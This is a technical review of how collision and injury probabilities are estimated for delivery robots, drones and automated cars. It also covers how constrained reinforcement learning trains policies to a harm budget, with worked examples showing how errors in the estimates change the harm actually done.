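A person's position now largely determines their position a tenth of a second later, so collisions at successive waypoints are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. Suppose a robot drives alongside a pedestrian for two seconds, and there is a 1% chance that it has misjudged the gap and scrapes against them the whole way. The probability of a collision is 1%. With 20 waypoints, adding the collision probabilities at each waypoint gives 20%, and multiplying the probabilities of avoiding a collision, then subtracting the result from 1, gives 18%. With 200 waypoints, the two methods give 200% and 87%. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) also reports that as the number of waypoints increases,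 the sum grows without limit and the product formula levels off at 1.

A better method uses the chance of a collision at each waypoint given that none has happened before. *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) accumulates probabilities this way, with a simplification that makes the calculation fast enough. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) notes that an approximate version of this method can still give estimates well above or below the true value. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) compares formulas with Monte Carlo simulation and finds one that always underestimates the probability and another that overestimates it in all but one case.

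Altendorfer and Wilkmann propose a *collision probability rate*, the chance per second that the other vehicle crosses the car's outline from outside. At each point on the outline, they multiply the predicted density by the speed of approach, then add up the results over all points and speeds. Integrating the rate over three seconds gives an upper bound on the probability of a collision in that time. The integral can exceed the true probability because it counts a path twice if the path enters the outline twice. When they tested the method against 3 million simulated paths for each of two starting positions, the bound held and in many cases was close to the simulated result.

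The failure rate suits a CMDP because multiplying it by the length of a step and the severity of the failure gives a cost for that step alone. These costs add up to a slightly cautious estimate of expected harm.

Li and Okhrin's cost counts the same danger repeatedly, so it does not add up in this way. Every tenth of a second, they base the cost on the highest risk in a forecast of up to two seconds, so one predicted collision can enter the total up to 20 times.

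Dividing the total by 20 would not correct it, because the number of repeats varies. In the invented example below, each encounter has a 1% chance of a collision.

| Encounter | Severity | Forecasts that include it | True expected harm | Total cost charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a visible pedestrian | 0.1 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian emerges from behind a van | 0.5 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

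The slow approach causes a fifth of the harm, but its cost function value is twice as high. Training a policy on this cost function would more strongly discourage the safer encounter.

A test with a real robot shows how large the error can be. Trevisan and colleagues drove a robot among five pedestrians for 65 seconds, during which its estimated collision probability averaged 2.3%. Adding up that probability five times a second, the planner's update rate in simulation, would give a total of about 7.5 collisions, but the robot had none. Mustafa and colleagues describe a related effect in planners that limit the collision probability at each step. The resulting risk is far below the limit, which they attribute to treating the steps as independent.

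Limiting each step's cost to collisions during that step avoids double counting. However, almost all of the cost then falls just before impact, when the policy can do little to avoid the collision, so training depends more on the cost critic.

### Drone failure chains

The formula for the expected number of deaths from a drone combines several estimates, from the crash rate to the lethality of the impact. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning in Metropolitan Environments*, consider the number of people hit the most uncertain of these. They multiply the average population density of an area by exp(1 − r²), where r is the distance in kilometres from an attraction such as a shopping centre. This makes the density 2.7 times the average at the attraction and equal to the average 1 km away. Within that distance, it implies 72% more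 people in total than the average density would. The estimated density also doesn't vary with the time of day.

Trees and buildings can soften the impact, so Pang and colleagues include shelter in their formula for the probability of death:

1 / (1 + √(α/β) × (β/E)^(1/(4S))).

E is the impact energy, α is 1,000,000 joules, β is 100 joules, and S is a sheltering coefficient between 0 and 1. A 2 kg drone that lands at 30 metres per second has an impact energy of 900 joules, and the probability of death is 71% if S is 0.1 and 3% if S is 0.5. A guess about how much trees shelter people can therefore change the expected number of deaths by a factor of 24.

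Multiplying averages can also misestimate harm when the failure rate and population density are correlated. Suppose a drone spends half its time over a park and half over a city centre. The park has 100 people per square kilometre, and the drone fails there 0.5 times per 1,000 hours. The centre has 1,900 people per square kilometre, and the drone fails there 1.5 times per 1,000 hours because tall buildings interfere with its navigation. The averages are 1,000 people per square kilometre and one failure per 1,000 hours, but the expected number of people hit is 45% higher than an estimate made by multiplying those averages.

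In *PRREACH*, Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) argue that drone operators lack the data to estimate how likely an accident is after a particular fault. They also criticise an existing framework because it averages risk over a whole area without considering where the drone can go. They instead use the drone's equations of motion to calculate every position it could reach with a weak rotor, a faulty sensor or a strong wind. They then average a hazard map, based on population density in Philadelphia, over those positions.

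This locates the danger better, but it treats every reachable position as equally likely, and the operator still needs to know how often each fault occurs. In one example with a weak rotor, the method reduces the estimated risk from 0.79 to 0.61. The simulation covers a quarter of a second (25 steps of 0.01 seconds), and a 79% chance of hitting someone in that time is not believable. The numbers may be useful for comparing controllers, but they can't serve as failure probabilities in a harm budget.

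### Counting collisions in a simulator

A designer can also run the policy many times in a simulator and divide the number of collisions by the number of runs. This counts each collision once and needs no assumption about independence between pedestrians or moments. However, it takes many runs when collisions are rare, because the relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of collisions. An error of 10% requires about 100 collisions. The delivery robot's slow pass has a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, so the designer would need to simulate about a million passes.

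Even after 1,000 passes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 30 times the rate assumed for the slow pass. Trevisan and colleagues' planner succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. A hundred runs are enough to show that their planner beats one with 43 successes, but far too few to check a budget of one serious injury per 10,000 trips.

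*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each result less weight. If a child runs into the road 100 times as often in the simulation as in the assumed traffic, each resulting collision counts as a hundredth of a collision. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* proposes a version that adjusts which situations it simulates as results come in. This reduces random error, but if the designer has guessed wrongly how often children run out, the estimate will still be wrong.

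### Classifiers trained on safety labels

Sometimes nobody can write down a formula for danger, but people can look at a whole trip and call it safe or unsafe. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a classifier on such labels. For each step it gives a score between 0 and 1, and the scores multiply to the estimated probability that the trip is safe:

P(safe) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T.

If the probability of a safe trip is 0.95 before a step and 0.76 after it, that step's score s is 0.76/0.95, or 0.8. Taking logarithms turns the product of the scores into a sum, so −ln s can serve as the cost of each step. Low and Kumar require at least 90% of trips to be safe, which gives a budget of −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The step with a score of 0.8 has a cost of 0.223, more than twice the budget.

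If the classifier is accurate, keeping the average sum of these costs within the budget guarantees that at least 90% of trips are safe. But Low and Kumar discount later costs during training. The guarantee then no longer holds, because a policy can stay within the budget by moving danger towards the end of the trip.

The classifier also can't recover the original measure of harm. Low and Kumar show that adding the same constant to a trip's total cost and to the budget leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so many combinations of cost and budget fit the same labels. Their estimate becomes exact only as the number of labelled trips grows without limit. In their experiments, a script labelled the trips using the true rule, whereas human labels would contain mistakes.

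The problem is worse when accidents are rare. A classifier needs unsafe examples, so a designer may train it on a set in which half of the trips are unsafe. If only 1% of real trips are unsafe, a score of 50% from that classifier corresponds to a true probability of about 1%, and using the raw score would overstate the risk by a factor of about 50. A training set with too few unsafe trips would make the classifier understate the risk.

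### Why the estimates are miscalibrated

A correct formula can still give a wrong probability if its inputs are wrong. The spread of a forecast matters most when a collision is unlikely. Suppose the predicted position of a pedestrian is 4 m to the side of the car's centre and the true spread is 1 m. Integrating over the car gives a collision probability of 1.3 in 1,000. If the forecaster reports a spread of 0.5 m, the result is about 1 in a billion, which makes a risky pass look safe. The same mistake overstates the risk when the predicted position is at the car's centre, because a narrower distribution puts more of the probability inside the car.

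Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, give a test for the spread of a Gaussian forecast. If the forecast is right, the squared distance from the predicted mean to the person's true position, measured in standard deviations (D²), follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The true position should then be within one standard deviation of the mean in 39% of cases, within two in 86% and within three in 99%. To their knowledge, most leading Gaussian forecasters have not been checked this way, because researchers usually judge forecasts by the distance between the predicted and true positions.

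Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trace the errors to the usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood. One part of it rewards a small spread, and another penalises true positions that fall many standard deviations from the mean. The two parts should balance at the correct spread, but they argue that training can end up with a spread that is much too small or much too large. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses a separate 10% of its data to find factors that rescale the spread of a pedestrian forecaster, with a factor above 1 where the original spread was too small. Because such a check depends mostly on ordinary walking, a forecaster can pass it and still be wrong about the rare pedestrian who suddenly runs.

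Engineers can also underestimate risk by treating failures with a common cause as independent. Suppose a robot has two sensors, each of which misses 1 in 100 pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each sensor's misses happen because low sun blinds both sensors at once, they both miss about 1 pedestrian in 200. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the probability of a joint failure by a factor of about 50, even with the correct figure for each sensor.

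People also react to the robot. In the corridor simulation by Trevisan and colleagues, pedestrians steer around the robot and each other, but the planner predicts that they will walk at a constant velocity. It may therefore choose a path that it estimates to be within the risk limit, then exceed the limit a moment later. Most people move out of a robot's way, which makes the true risk lower than a constant-velocity forecast implies, but a curious child may walk towards it, which makes the risk higher. People's reactions also depend on how the robot drives, so estimates calibrated for a cautious policy may be wrong for a fast one.

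Finally, a simulator may provide information that a real vehicle would not have. Li and Okhrin use a learned forecaster for nearby vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they use the true recorded paths with random noise added. Each of these forecasts is therefore centred on where the person actually went. If a pedestrian at the kerb happened to stay there, the cost function assigns almost no harm to driving past at speed, even though some people in the same position would have stepped out.

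## Training a policy under a harm limit

Once each step has an estimated harm of p̂ × h and the trip has a harm limit d, the designer can train the policy. Most learning algorithms maximise a single score, so the usual approach replaces the limit with a penalty on harm, weighted by a multiplier λ.

### From a limit to a price

The method starts from the *Lagrangian*, a formula that charges a policy for exceeding the budget and credits it for staying below:

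L(π, λ) = E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d).

Here π is the policy and λ ≥ 0. Because λd is the same for every policy, maximising L at a fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc at each step.

Let g(λ) be the highest L that any policy achieves for a given λ. If a policy meets the limit, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the policy's L is at least as high as its reward. This means g(λ) can't be lower than the best reward within the limit. The right λ is the one that minimizes g(λ). For the delivery robot, always going fast gives L = 10 − 0.0004λ, and always going slowly gives L = 6 + 0.00009λ.

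| λ (reward per serious injury) | L if always fast | L if always slow | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| 4,000 | 8.40 | 6.36 | 8.40 |
| 8,163 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 6.73 |
| 12,000 | 5.20 | 7.08 | 7.08 |

The minimum of g(λ) is 6.73, at λ = 4 ÷ 0.00049, or about 8,163, which is also the fixed penalty at which the two passes tie. This minimum equals the average reward of the mix with 18.4% fast trips because the robot can choose between the passes at random. If it had to treat every pedestrian the same way, its best reward within the budget would be 6, but the minimum of g(λ) would still be 6.73.

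Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the limit. For the robot, raising the limit from one to two serious injuries per 10,000 trips would add 8,163 × 0.0001, or 0.82, to the average reward. λ depends on the task and doesn't measure how bad an injury is. If the operator doubled every reward, λ would double to about 16,327 and the robot would drive the same way. Under a fixed penalty of 12,000, doubling the rewards would switch the robot from always driving slowly to always driving fast.

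### One round of training

The algorithm doesn't know the right λ in advance, so it repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of trips and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost per trip, Ĉ.
3. Change the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. Raise λ if Ĉ is above d and lower it if Ĉ is below: λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)).

The step size α sets how quickly λ changes. Suppose α is 1,000,000, λ starts at zero, and the robot switches completely to whichever pass scores higher at the current λ.

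| Round | λ at the start | Pass | Ĉ | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.0005 | 400 |
| 21 | 8,000 | Fast | 0.0005 | 8,400 |
| 22 | 8,400 | Slow | 0.00001 | 8,310 |
| 24 | 8,220 | Slow | 0.00001 | 8,130 |
| 25 | 8,130 | Fast | 0.0005 | 8,530 |

For the first 21 rounds the robot goes fast, and its expected harm is five times the limit. After that, λ hovers around 8,163, rising by 400 after a fast round and falling by 90 after a slow one. In the long run it can stay there only if 90 of every 490 rounds, or 18.4%, are fast. The best mix of fast and slow therefore appears only in the average over many rounds, because each round's policy is entirely one or the other. An engineer who stops after round 25 and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that always goes fast.

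The step size looks huge because the number of serious injuries per trip is so small. If the engineer counts serious injuries per 10,000 trips instead, d is 1, λ settles near 0.82, and a step size of 0.01 gives exactly the same training.

Rare accidents also make Ĉ noisy if the simulator counts harm only when an injury happens. A policy that exactly meets the robot's budget causes an average of 0.1 serious injuries per 1,000 trips, so about 90% of 1,000-trip batches contain none. λ falls by 100 after a batch with no injuries and rises by 900 after a batch with one. Using a risk model to count p̂ × h for every pass removes most of this noise.

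When the cost is computed from p̂, nothing in the training loop depends on true harm. If the true collision probability of a fast pass were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the multiplier, the share of fast trips and the training curve would all be the same. A cost curve that levels off at d shows that the optimiser works, but it isn't evidence that p̂ is right. An error in the cost critic has a similar effect, since step 3 relies on the critic's predictions.

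### Randomness and the people it exposes

For small problems with known probabilities, engineers can calculate the best policy without a multiplier. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the method, which represents a policy by how often each action occurs in each state. Total reward and total cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly. The best policy may be randomised.

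How the robot randomises matters to the people it passes. If it chooses its speed at random before every pass, each pedestrian has the same 18.4% chance of a fast pass and, before that choice, the same expected harm of 0.0001. An operator could get the same averages by programming 18.4% of its robots to go fast every time. Both fleets would meet the budget, but in the second, people who live on a fast robot's route would bear 50 times the expected harm of people on a slow robot's route on every pass. A separate cap on each resident's yearly expected harm could rule that out.

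The policy relies less on randomness in a more varied city. Suppose a third of trips use wide pavements, a third use ordinary ones and a third pass a school gate, and that going fast always gains 4 points. The extra expected harm of a fast pass is 0.0001 on the wide pavement, 0.00049 on the ordinary one and 0.002 at the school. With the same budget, the best policy always goes fast on wide pavements, never goes fast at the school, and chooses at random only on ordinary pavements, where it goes fast 35% of the time. The multiplier is again 8,163, and the robot always goes fast where the reward per expected injury exceeds it.

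Engineers often remove the randomness after training by always taking the policy's most probable action. This is safe for the original robot, because its more probable action is the slow pass. But if the limit were three serious injuries per 10,000 trips, the best mix would be 59% fast. Without the randomness, the robot would go fast every time and cause five serious injuries per 10,000 trips, which is over the limit.

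In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) want policies that have no randomness, because these are easier to explain, and that meet the limit in every state. They show that a simple learner can then fail to converge. In their example, an agent stands next to a failure state on its left and can try to move left or right. It moves in the direction it chose 70% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The agent loses a point with each step, so going left earns more because the episode ends sooner. It must keep its chance of failure at or below 85%.

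If the current policy is to go right, the learner calculates that going left once, then right from then on, leads to failure 82% of the time. This is within the limit, so it switches to going left. But always going left fails 89% of the time, which is over the limit, so the learner switches back, and the cycle never ends. The estimates are correct at every stage, but they change because the chance of failure after an action depends on what the policy does next.

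A policy that randomly chose left about 82% of the time would fail exactly 85% of the time and end the cycle. Lee and colleagues instead propose an algorithm with recursive constraints, along with an approximate version that needs less computation and is more cautious than necessary. They also warn that some training settings can make this instability look like ordinary noise.

### Overshoot and the PID multiplier

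Training with a multiplier tends to make expected harm swing above and below the limit, even when the policy changes gradually. Suppose the multiplier λ has reached 8,163 but the robot still goes fast on 30% of trips, which puts its expected harm 57% over the limit. λ keeps rising until the share of fast trips drops to 18.4%. By then λ is too high, so the share keeps falling, to about 7%, before λ comes back down. With small, simple updates to λ and the share of fast trips, the swing repeats at the same size indefinitely. Expected harm averages out to the limit, but the robot is over the limit for half of each cycle.

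Overshooting the harm limit during training hurts nobody in simulation, but it makes the final policy depend on when training stops. If a robot learns on a real pavement, every overshoot puts pedestrians at extra risk.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. A PID controller, like the one in a car's cruise control, combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. With e = Ĉ − d, their multiplier is

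λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (latest rise in Ĉ)).

The ordinary update uses only the sum of past differences between expected harm and the limit. It reacts late because earlier excesses stay in the sum. The K_P term raises the multiplier as soon as expected harm exceeds the limit and removes the increase as soon as harm returns to it. With K_P at 10,000,000, this term would immediately add 570 to the multiplier when the robot makes 30% of its trips fast, and nothing at 18.4%, which damps the oscillation in the multiplier. The K_D term raises the multiplier while expected harm is still rising towards the limit.

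Stooke and colleagues reported better results with this controller than with earlier methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The engineer has to choose three constants instead of one step size. Since e is computed from Ĉ, if the probabilities are wrong, the controller brings the policy just as smoothly to the wrong level of harm.

### Trust-region updates

An older alternative limits the size of each policy change. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam and colleagues look for the best new policy within a small distance δ of the current one, a *trust region*, and require its predicted harm to stay within the limit. They recompute the multiplier for every update, so it doesn't accumulate earlier violations of the limit. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm first reduces harm and ignores reward.

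If the current policy meets the limit, they prove that the next one satisfies

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change, over all states, in predicted future cost from taking the new policy's next action instead of the old one's. The guarantee is weak for small harm budgets. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 × ε. Even if ε is only 0.00001, the new policy could by this formula exceed a budget of 0.0001 by a factor of about 140. Real overshoots are usually far smaller, but the proof doesn't promise it.

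The proof also assumes an exact solution to each update. The practical algorithm uses linear approximations of reward and cost and estimates both from a limited number of trips, so it can exceed the budget in ways the formula doesn't account for. These estimates come from the same simulator and risk model as everything else.

Neither refinement has replaced the plain multiplier. In their April 2026 survey, Kushwaha and colleagues still present it as the basis of many practical algorithms, and Li and Okhrin used it in 2025 for their simulated car.

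### Li and Okhrin's driving experiment

Li and Okhrin combine the multiplier with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. The policy chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds. Conventional controllers then steer the car along a smooth path. The policy's inputs cover the eight nearest vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists, and its neural network has a memory for recent movements.

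They trained each agent on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. Training lasted 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 42 hours of driving. In *ethical* mode the cost covers the risk to everyone, and in *selfish* mode it covers only the risk to the car. The table gives the mean risk to other road users in the tests at three cost limits. The agents in the first two rows have no limit, so their figures are the same at all three. All agents use the ethical cost except the selfish one and the one without a harm cost.

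| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Limit, but no memory | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Limit, but no prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Full agent | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Full agent, selfish mode | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |

At the tightest limit, the full agent's risk to others was 82% lower than that of the agent without a harm cost. All agents reached similar rewards in training, so the reduction seems to have sacrificed little reward. A fixed penalty without a limit cut the risk by 60%, so most of the reduction didn't require a limit. Li and Okhrin report only one fixed penalty, and a better weight might have brought the risk closer to the full agent's.

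Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the full agent's risk to others from 0.099 to 0.071. This reduction is less certain than the drop from 0.398, because the spread around the 0.071 mean is 0.074, larger than the mean. Li and Okhrin write that tighter limits also reduced risk in selfish mode, but the middle limit gave the highest risk in that mode.

They also argue that protecting others reduces the risk to the car. At the tightest limit, that risk was 0.029 for the ethical agent and 0.041 for the selfish one, compared with 0.082 without a harm cost. At the loosest limit, however, the risk was higher for the ethical agent (0.031) than for the selfish one (0.025).

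Li and Okhrin do not derive their three limits from a target number of injuries. Li, Yuan and colleagues, who train a car to merge into traffic, calculate their limit from the user's risk preference. If that limit also covers harm to people outside the car, an impatient user could loosen it and put those people at greater risk.

### Replaying rare dangers

A policy trained under a harm limit can still exceed that limit, even by its own estimates. When the full agent was compared with versions that had a part removed, only the full agent met a limit of 1.0 during training. At the tightest limit, the agent without memory posed more risk to others than the agent with a fixed penalty and no limit.

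Prioritised replay helped because the cost was near zero for most steps, with rare spikes. Soft actor-critic stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, so a uniform sample contains few dangerous moments. Li and Okhrin replay a step more often if the agent's predictions for it were badly wrong. The priority is

w_r × |reward error| + w_c × |cost error|,

where the two weights add up to 1 and the larger error gets the larger weight. They keep the ratio of the weights between 0.2 and 5. Suppose the prediction for an ordinary step is wrong by 1 for reward and 0.01 for cost. The weights are then 5/6 and 1/6, and the priority is 0.84. If a near miss has a cost error of 4 and the same reward error, its weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and its priority is 3.4, so the algorithm can replay it about four times as often.

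Replaying dangerous steps more often also distorts their frequency. If 1 in 100 passes through a situation has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, the true average is 0.01, but replaying that one pass four times as often as the others raises the sample average to 0.039. Li and Okhrin correct for this by giving frequently replayed steps less weight in each update. The correction is partial at first and becomes complete towards the end of training, so stopping early could leave the predicted costs distorted.

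Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, also use prioritised replay to deal with sparse costs. They base the priority on errors in a learned estimate of whether an action can lead to an unsafe state, and report near-maximal safety on driving and control tasks.

### What the driving tests measured

Li and Okhrin scored the test drives with the same risk formula they used in training. The drop from 0.398 to 0.071 therefore shows that the policy learned to lower this score in new scenarios, but it doesn't test whether the score is calibrated. The formula gives a collision probability of zero whenever the predicted outlines don't overlap, so a policy could lower its score by passing just outside them. Taken literally, 0.398 would mean that ordinary driving exposes others to roughly a 40% chance of serious injury, which is implausible for normal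 traffic.

Li and Okhrin also checked the agents using *time-to-collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and path. Calculating it requires neither a collision probability nor a severity. They counted a moment as critical if the time-to-collision was under two seconds and the estimated risk to others exceeded 0.25. The agent without a harm cost had the most critical moments, and the full ethical agent had three isolated ones.

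This check is only partly independent, because half of the criterion is the risk score itself. A close call that the formula rates as harmless doesn't count. The comparison also covers the car's time-to-collision only with other vehicles, not with pedestrians or cyclists. Even if it included them, a child standing still at the kerb would have no time-to-collision until they stepped into the road.

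Four selected scenarios show how the agents behaved. Behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, the full agent held back while the others tried to overtake. When another car merged from the right, the agent without a harm cost and the one without prioritised replay both hit it, the one without memory narrowly missed it, and the full agent gave way. In a conflict with a left-turning car, the agent without a harm cost crashed again. These differences in behaviour don't depend on the risk formula. But Li and Okhrin don't give a collision rate for all 75 test scenarios, and even zero collisions in 75 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 4% per scenario.

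The figures above all come from the August 2025 version of the paper. Li and Okhrin revised it in November and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). They now claim 25% to 45% fewer conflicts at matched task success, with comfort measures within 5%, over two benchmarks and five random seeds. If they count conflicts from the vehicles' actual movements, as traffic engineers usually do, this is better evidence of safer driving than the 82% drop in the risk score, but the effect is much smaller.

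## How errors in the probabilities change the harm actually done

Training brings the estimated harm to the budget, but the true harm can be several times higher or lower. A short formula gives the difference between estimated and true harm for any policy. The true harm is more likely to be above the budget than below it, because a policy earns more reward by choosing actions whose risk the estimator understates.

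### The error identity

Take a policy and change nothing except the failure probabilities. The true cost of a step is p × h, and the estimated cost is p̂ × h. The policy and the dynamics are the same in both calculations, so the machine reaches each state equally often in both. Subtracting one total from the other, step by step, gives

true harm − estimated harm = E[sum over steps t of γᵗ × h × (p − p̂)].

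Here h, p and p̂ are evaluated at the state and action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for an undiscounted sum over a trip. Lobel and Parr (2024) write the value of any policy as a sum of this kind over the states it visits in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The identity assumes that a collision doesn't change the rest of the trip, but the assumption matters little when collisions are rare.

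If every estimate is a third of the true probability, the true expected harm is three times the estimate. A policy that uses its full budget then injures, on average, three times as many people as the budget allows. A designer who knew about this error could divide the budget by three, but real errors vary from one situation to the next, so no single correction works for all of them.

An error in a failure probability changes the expected harm in proportion to the failure's severity. Suppose the delivery robot's estimator understates the collision probability by 0.001. If half of collisions at high speed cause a serious injury and a tenth at low speed do, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.0005 higher than estimated for each fast pass and 0.0001 higher for each slow one. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the total. A robot whose estimator overstates the risk in parks and understates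 it outside schools can therefore meet its harm budget exactly while exposing children outside schools to more harm than intended.

An error in an action's failure probability also matters in proportion to how often the policy takes that action, so a test on data from an earlier policy can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the data come from a cautious robot in a city, which usually passes people through wide gaps and rarely through narrow ones. The estimator correctly predicts 1 collision per 10,000 passes through wide gaps, but it predicts 2 per 10,000 for narrow gaps when the true rate is 20. Narrow gaps save time and look only slightly riskier, so a policy newly trained on these estimates uses them often.

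| Policy | Share of passes through narrow gaps | Predicted collisions per 100,000 passes | True expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy that collected the data | 1% | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| New policy | 60% | 16 | 124 |

The estimator looks well calibrated on the old data because a count of about ten collisions varies by about three in either direction by chance. Under the new policy, it predicts about an eighth of the true collisions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reflects this problem in its bound on the error in a policy's estimated value, which has one term for the learned model's inaccuracy and one for how far the policy departs from the policy that collected the data.

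### When the dynamics are wrong too

A simulator can also send the machine to the wrong states. The identity then gains a term for each step:

γ × (average estimated future harm over the true next states − average over the simulated next states).

In deployment, expected harm is an average over real trips instead of simulated ones. Suppose that a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of the robot in 1 of 1,000 simulated passes and 1 of 100 real ones, and that such a pass has an expected harm of 0.02. Even if the risk model is right about every state, the expected harm from this situation is 0.00002 in simulation and 0.0002 on the street. The robot's budget is 0.0001, so the real expected harm from this situation is twice the budget, although in simulation it was only a fifth of it.

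The *simulation lemma* limits how large the total error can be. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the original version is

|true value − estimated value| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

ε_R is the largest error in the expected cost of a step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, which means the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities. The squared term makes errors in the dynamics expensive over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, an ε_R of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error, while an ε_T of 0.01 adds up to 49.5, when the largest possible total cost is 100.

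Lobel and Parr show that this bound is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the model can misplace more probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. With ε_T at 0.1, the original bound is 495, which is impossible. They derive a tighter one:

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The bound is 33.1 when ε_T is 0.01 and 83.2 when it is 0.1. No tighter bound is possible, because there is a case that reaches it. For example, a robot is permanently stuck in a crowd and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, but its simulator gives it a 0.5% chance per step of leaving for an empty street. The true discounted cost is 100 and the simulated cost is 66.9, a difference of 33.1.

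The bound is too loose to certify a small harm budget. If each step of the delivery robot's trip has an expected harm of at most 0.0005, an ε_T of 0.01 allows an error of 0.0166, which is 166 times the budget of 0.0001. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) interprets Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that better analysis won't solve this problem, and that researchers should instead change what the simulator is trained to predict accurately.

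In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) trained policies with a standard constrained method on one fixed model, then tested whether the policies kept to their limits under the worst dynamics in a set around that model. Their limits set a minimum for a useful quantity instead of a maximum for a harmful one, but the same logic applies. The standard method broke the limit in a gambling problem and in Frozen Lake, a small grid game. It kept the limit in N-chain, but so did every other method, including one that ignored the limit. A policy with some slack is more likely to keep to its limit when the model is wrong, but a policy trained under a harm budget usually has none.

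### The delivery robot with a wrong probability

The delivery robot's designers believe that 1 in 1,000 fast passes ends in a collision, so under its policy the robot goes fast on 18.4% of trips. In the table, this policy stays the same while the true collision probability varies.

| True collision probability of a fast pass | Serious injuries per 10,000 trips | Best share of fast trips, if the designers knew | Reward of that policy |
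|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.39 | 57.4% | 8.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 18.4% | 6.73 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 2.84 | 6.0% | 6.24 |

If the true probability is 3 in 1,000, the harm is 2.8 times the budget. It is slightly less than three times because the slow passes, whose probability is correct, contribute a little of the harm. The multiplier is also wrong. It settles at 8,163 points of reward per serious injury during training, but the robot actually gains only about 2,685 points for each extra injury its fast passes cause.

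If the true probability is 1 in 3,000, the harm is 39% of the budget. Pedestrians are safer than the operator promised, but the robot earns 6.73 when it could have earned 8.30. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in a wrong model loses at most twice the model's error in value, but their argument does not carry over to problems with a limit. The robot loses about 1.6 points per trip, although by that argument it should lose nothing, since its model has the rewards and the dynamics exactly right. The loss occurs because the overstated risk makes the better policy appear to exceed the budget, so that policy is rejected during training.

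Overstating and understating the risk by the same factor don't cancel out. If the designers are equally likely to overstate or understate it by a factor of three, the expected harm averages 1.61 times the budget. People who live near the robot bear the excess harm when the risk is understated, whereas the operator loses money when it is overstated and so has a reason to look for the mistake.

To address overstated risk, Mustafa and colleagues run three planners side by side, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20% on the collision probability at each step. After each planning round, they re-estimate the risk of every plan with a separate calculation, and the robot follows the most permissive planner whose plan stays below 5%. This recovers speed when the original limits are too strict. But testing three plans gives more chances of finding one with a low estimate, and the selection rule favors the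 planner that allowed the most risk. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) point out in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that methods like this assume the estimated probabilities are meaningful.

### Why training finds understated risks

In the delivery robot example, only one probability was wrong, and it could have been too high or too low. A policy that chooses among many routes, gaps and speeds relies on many probabilities, each with its own error, and it will tend to choose options that look safer than they are.

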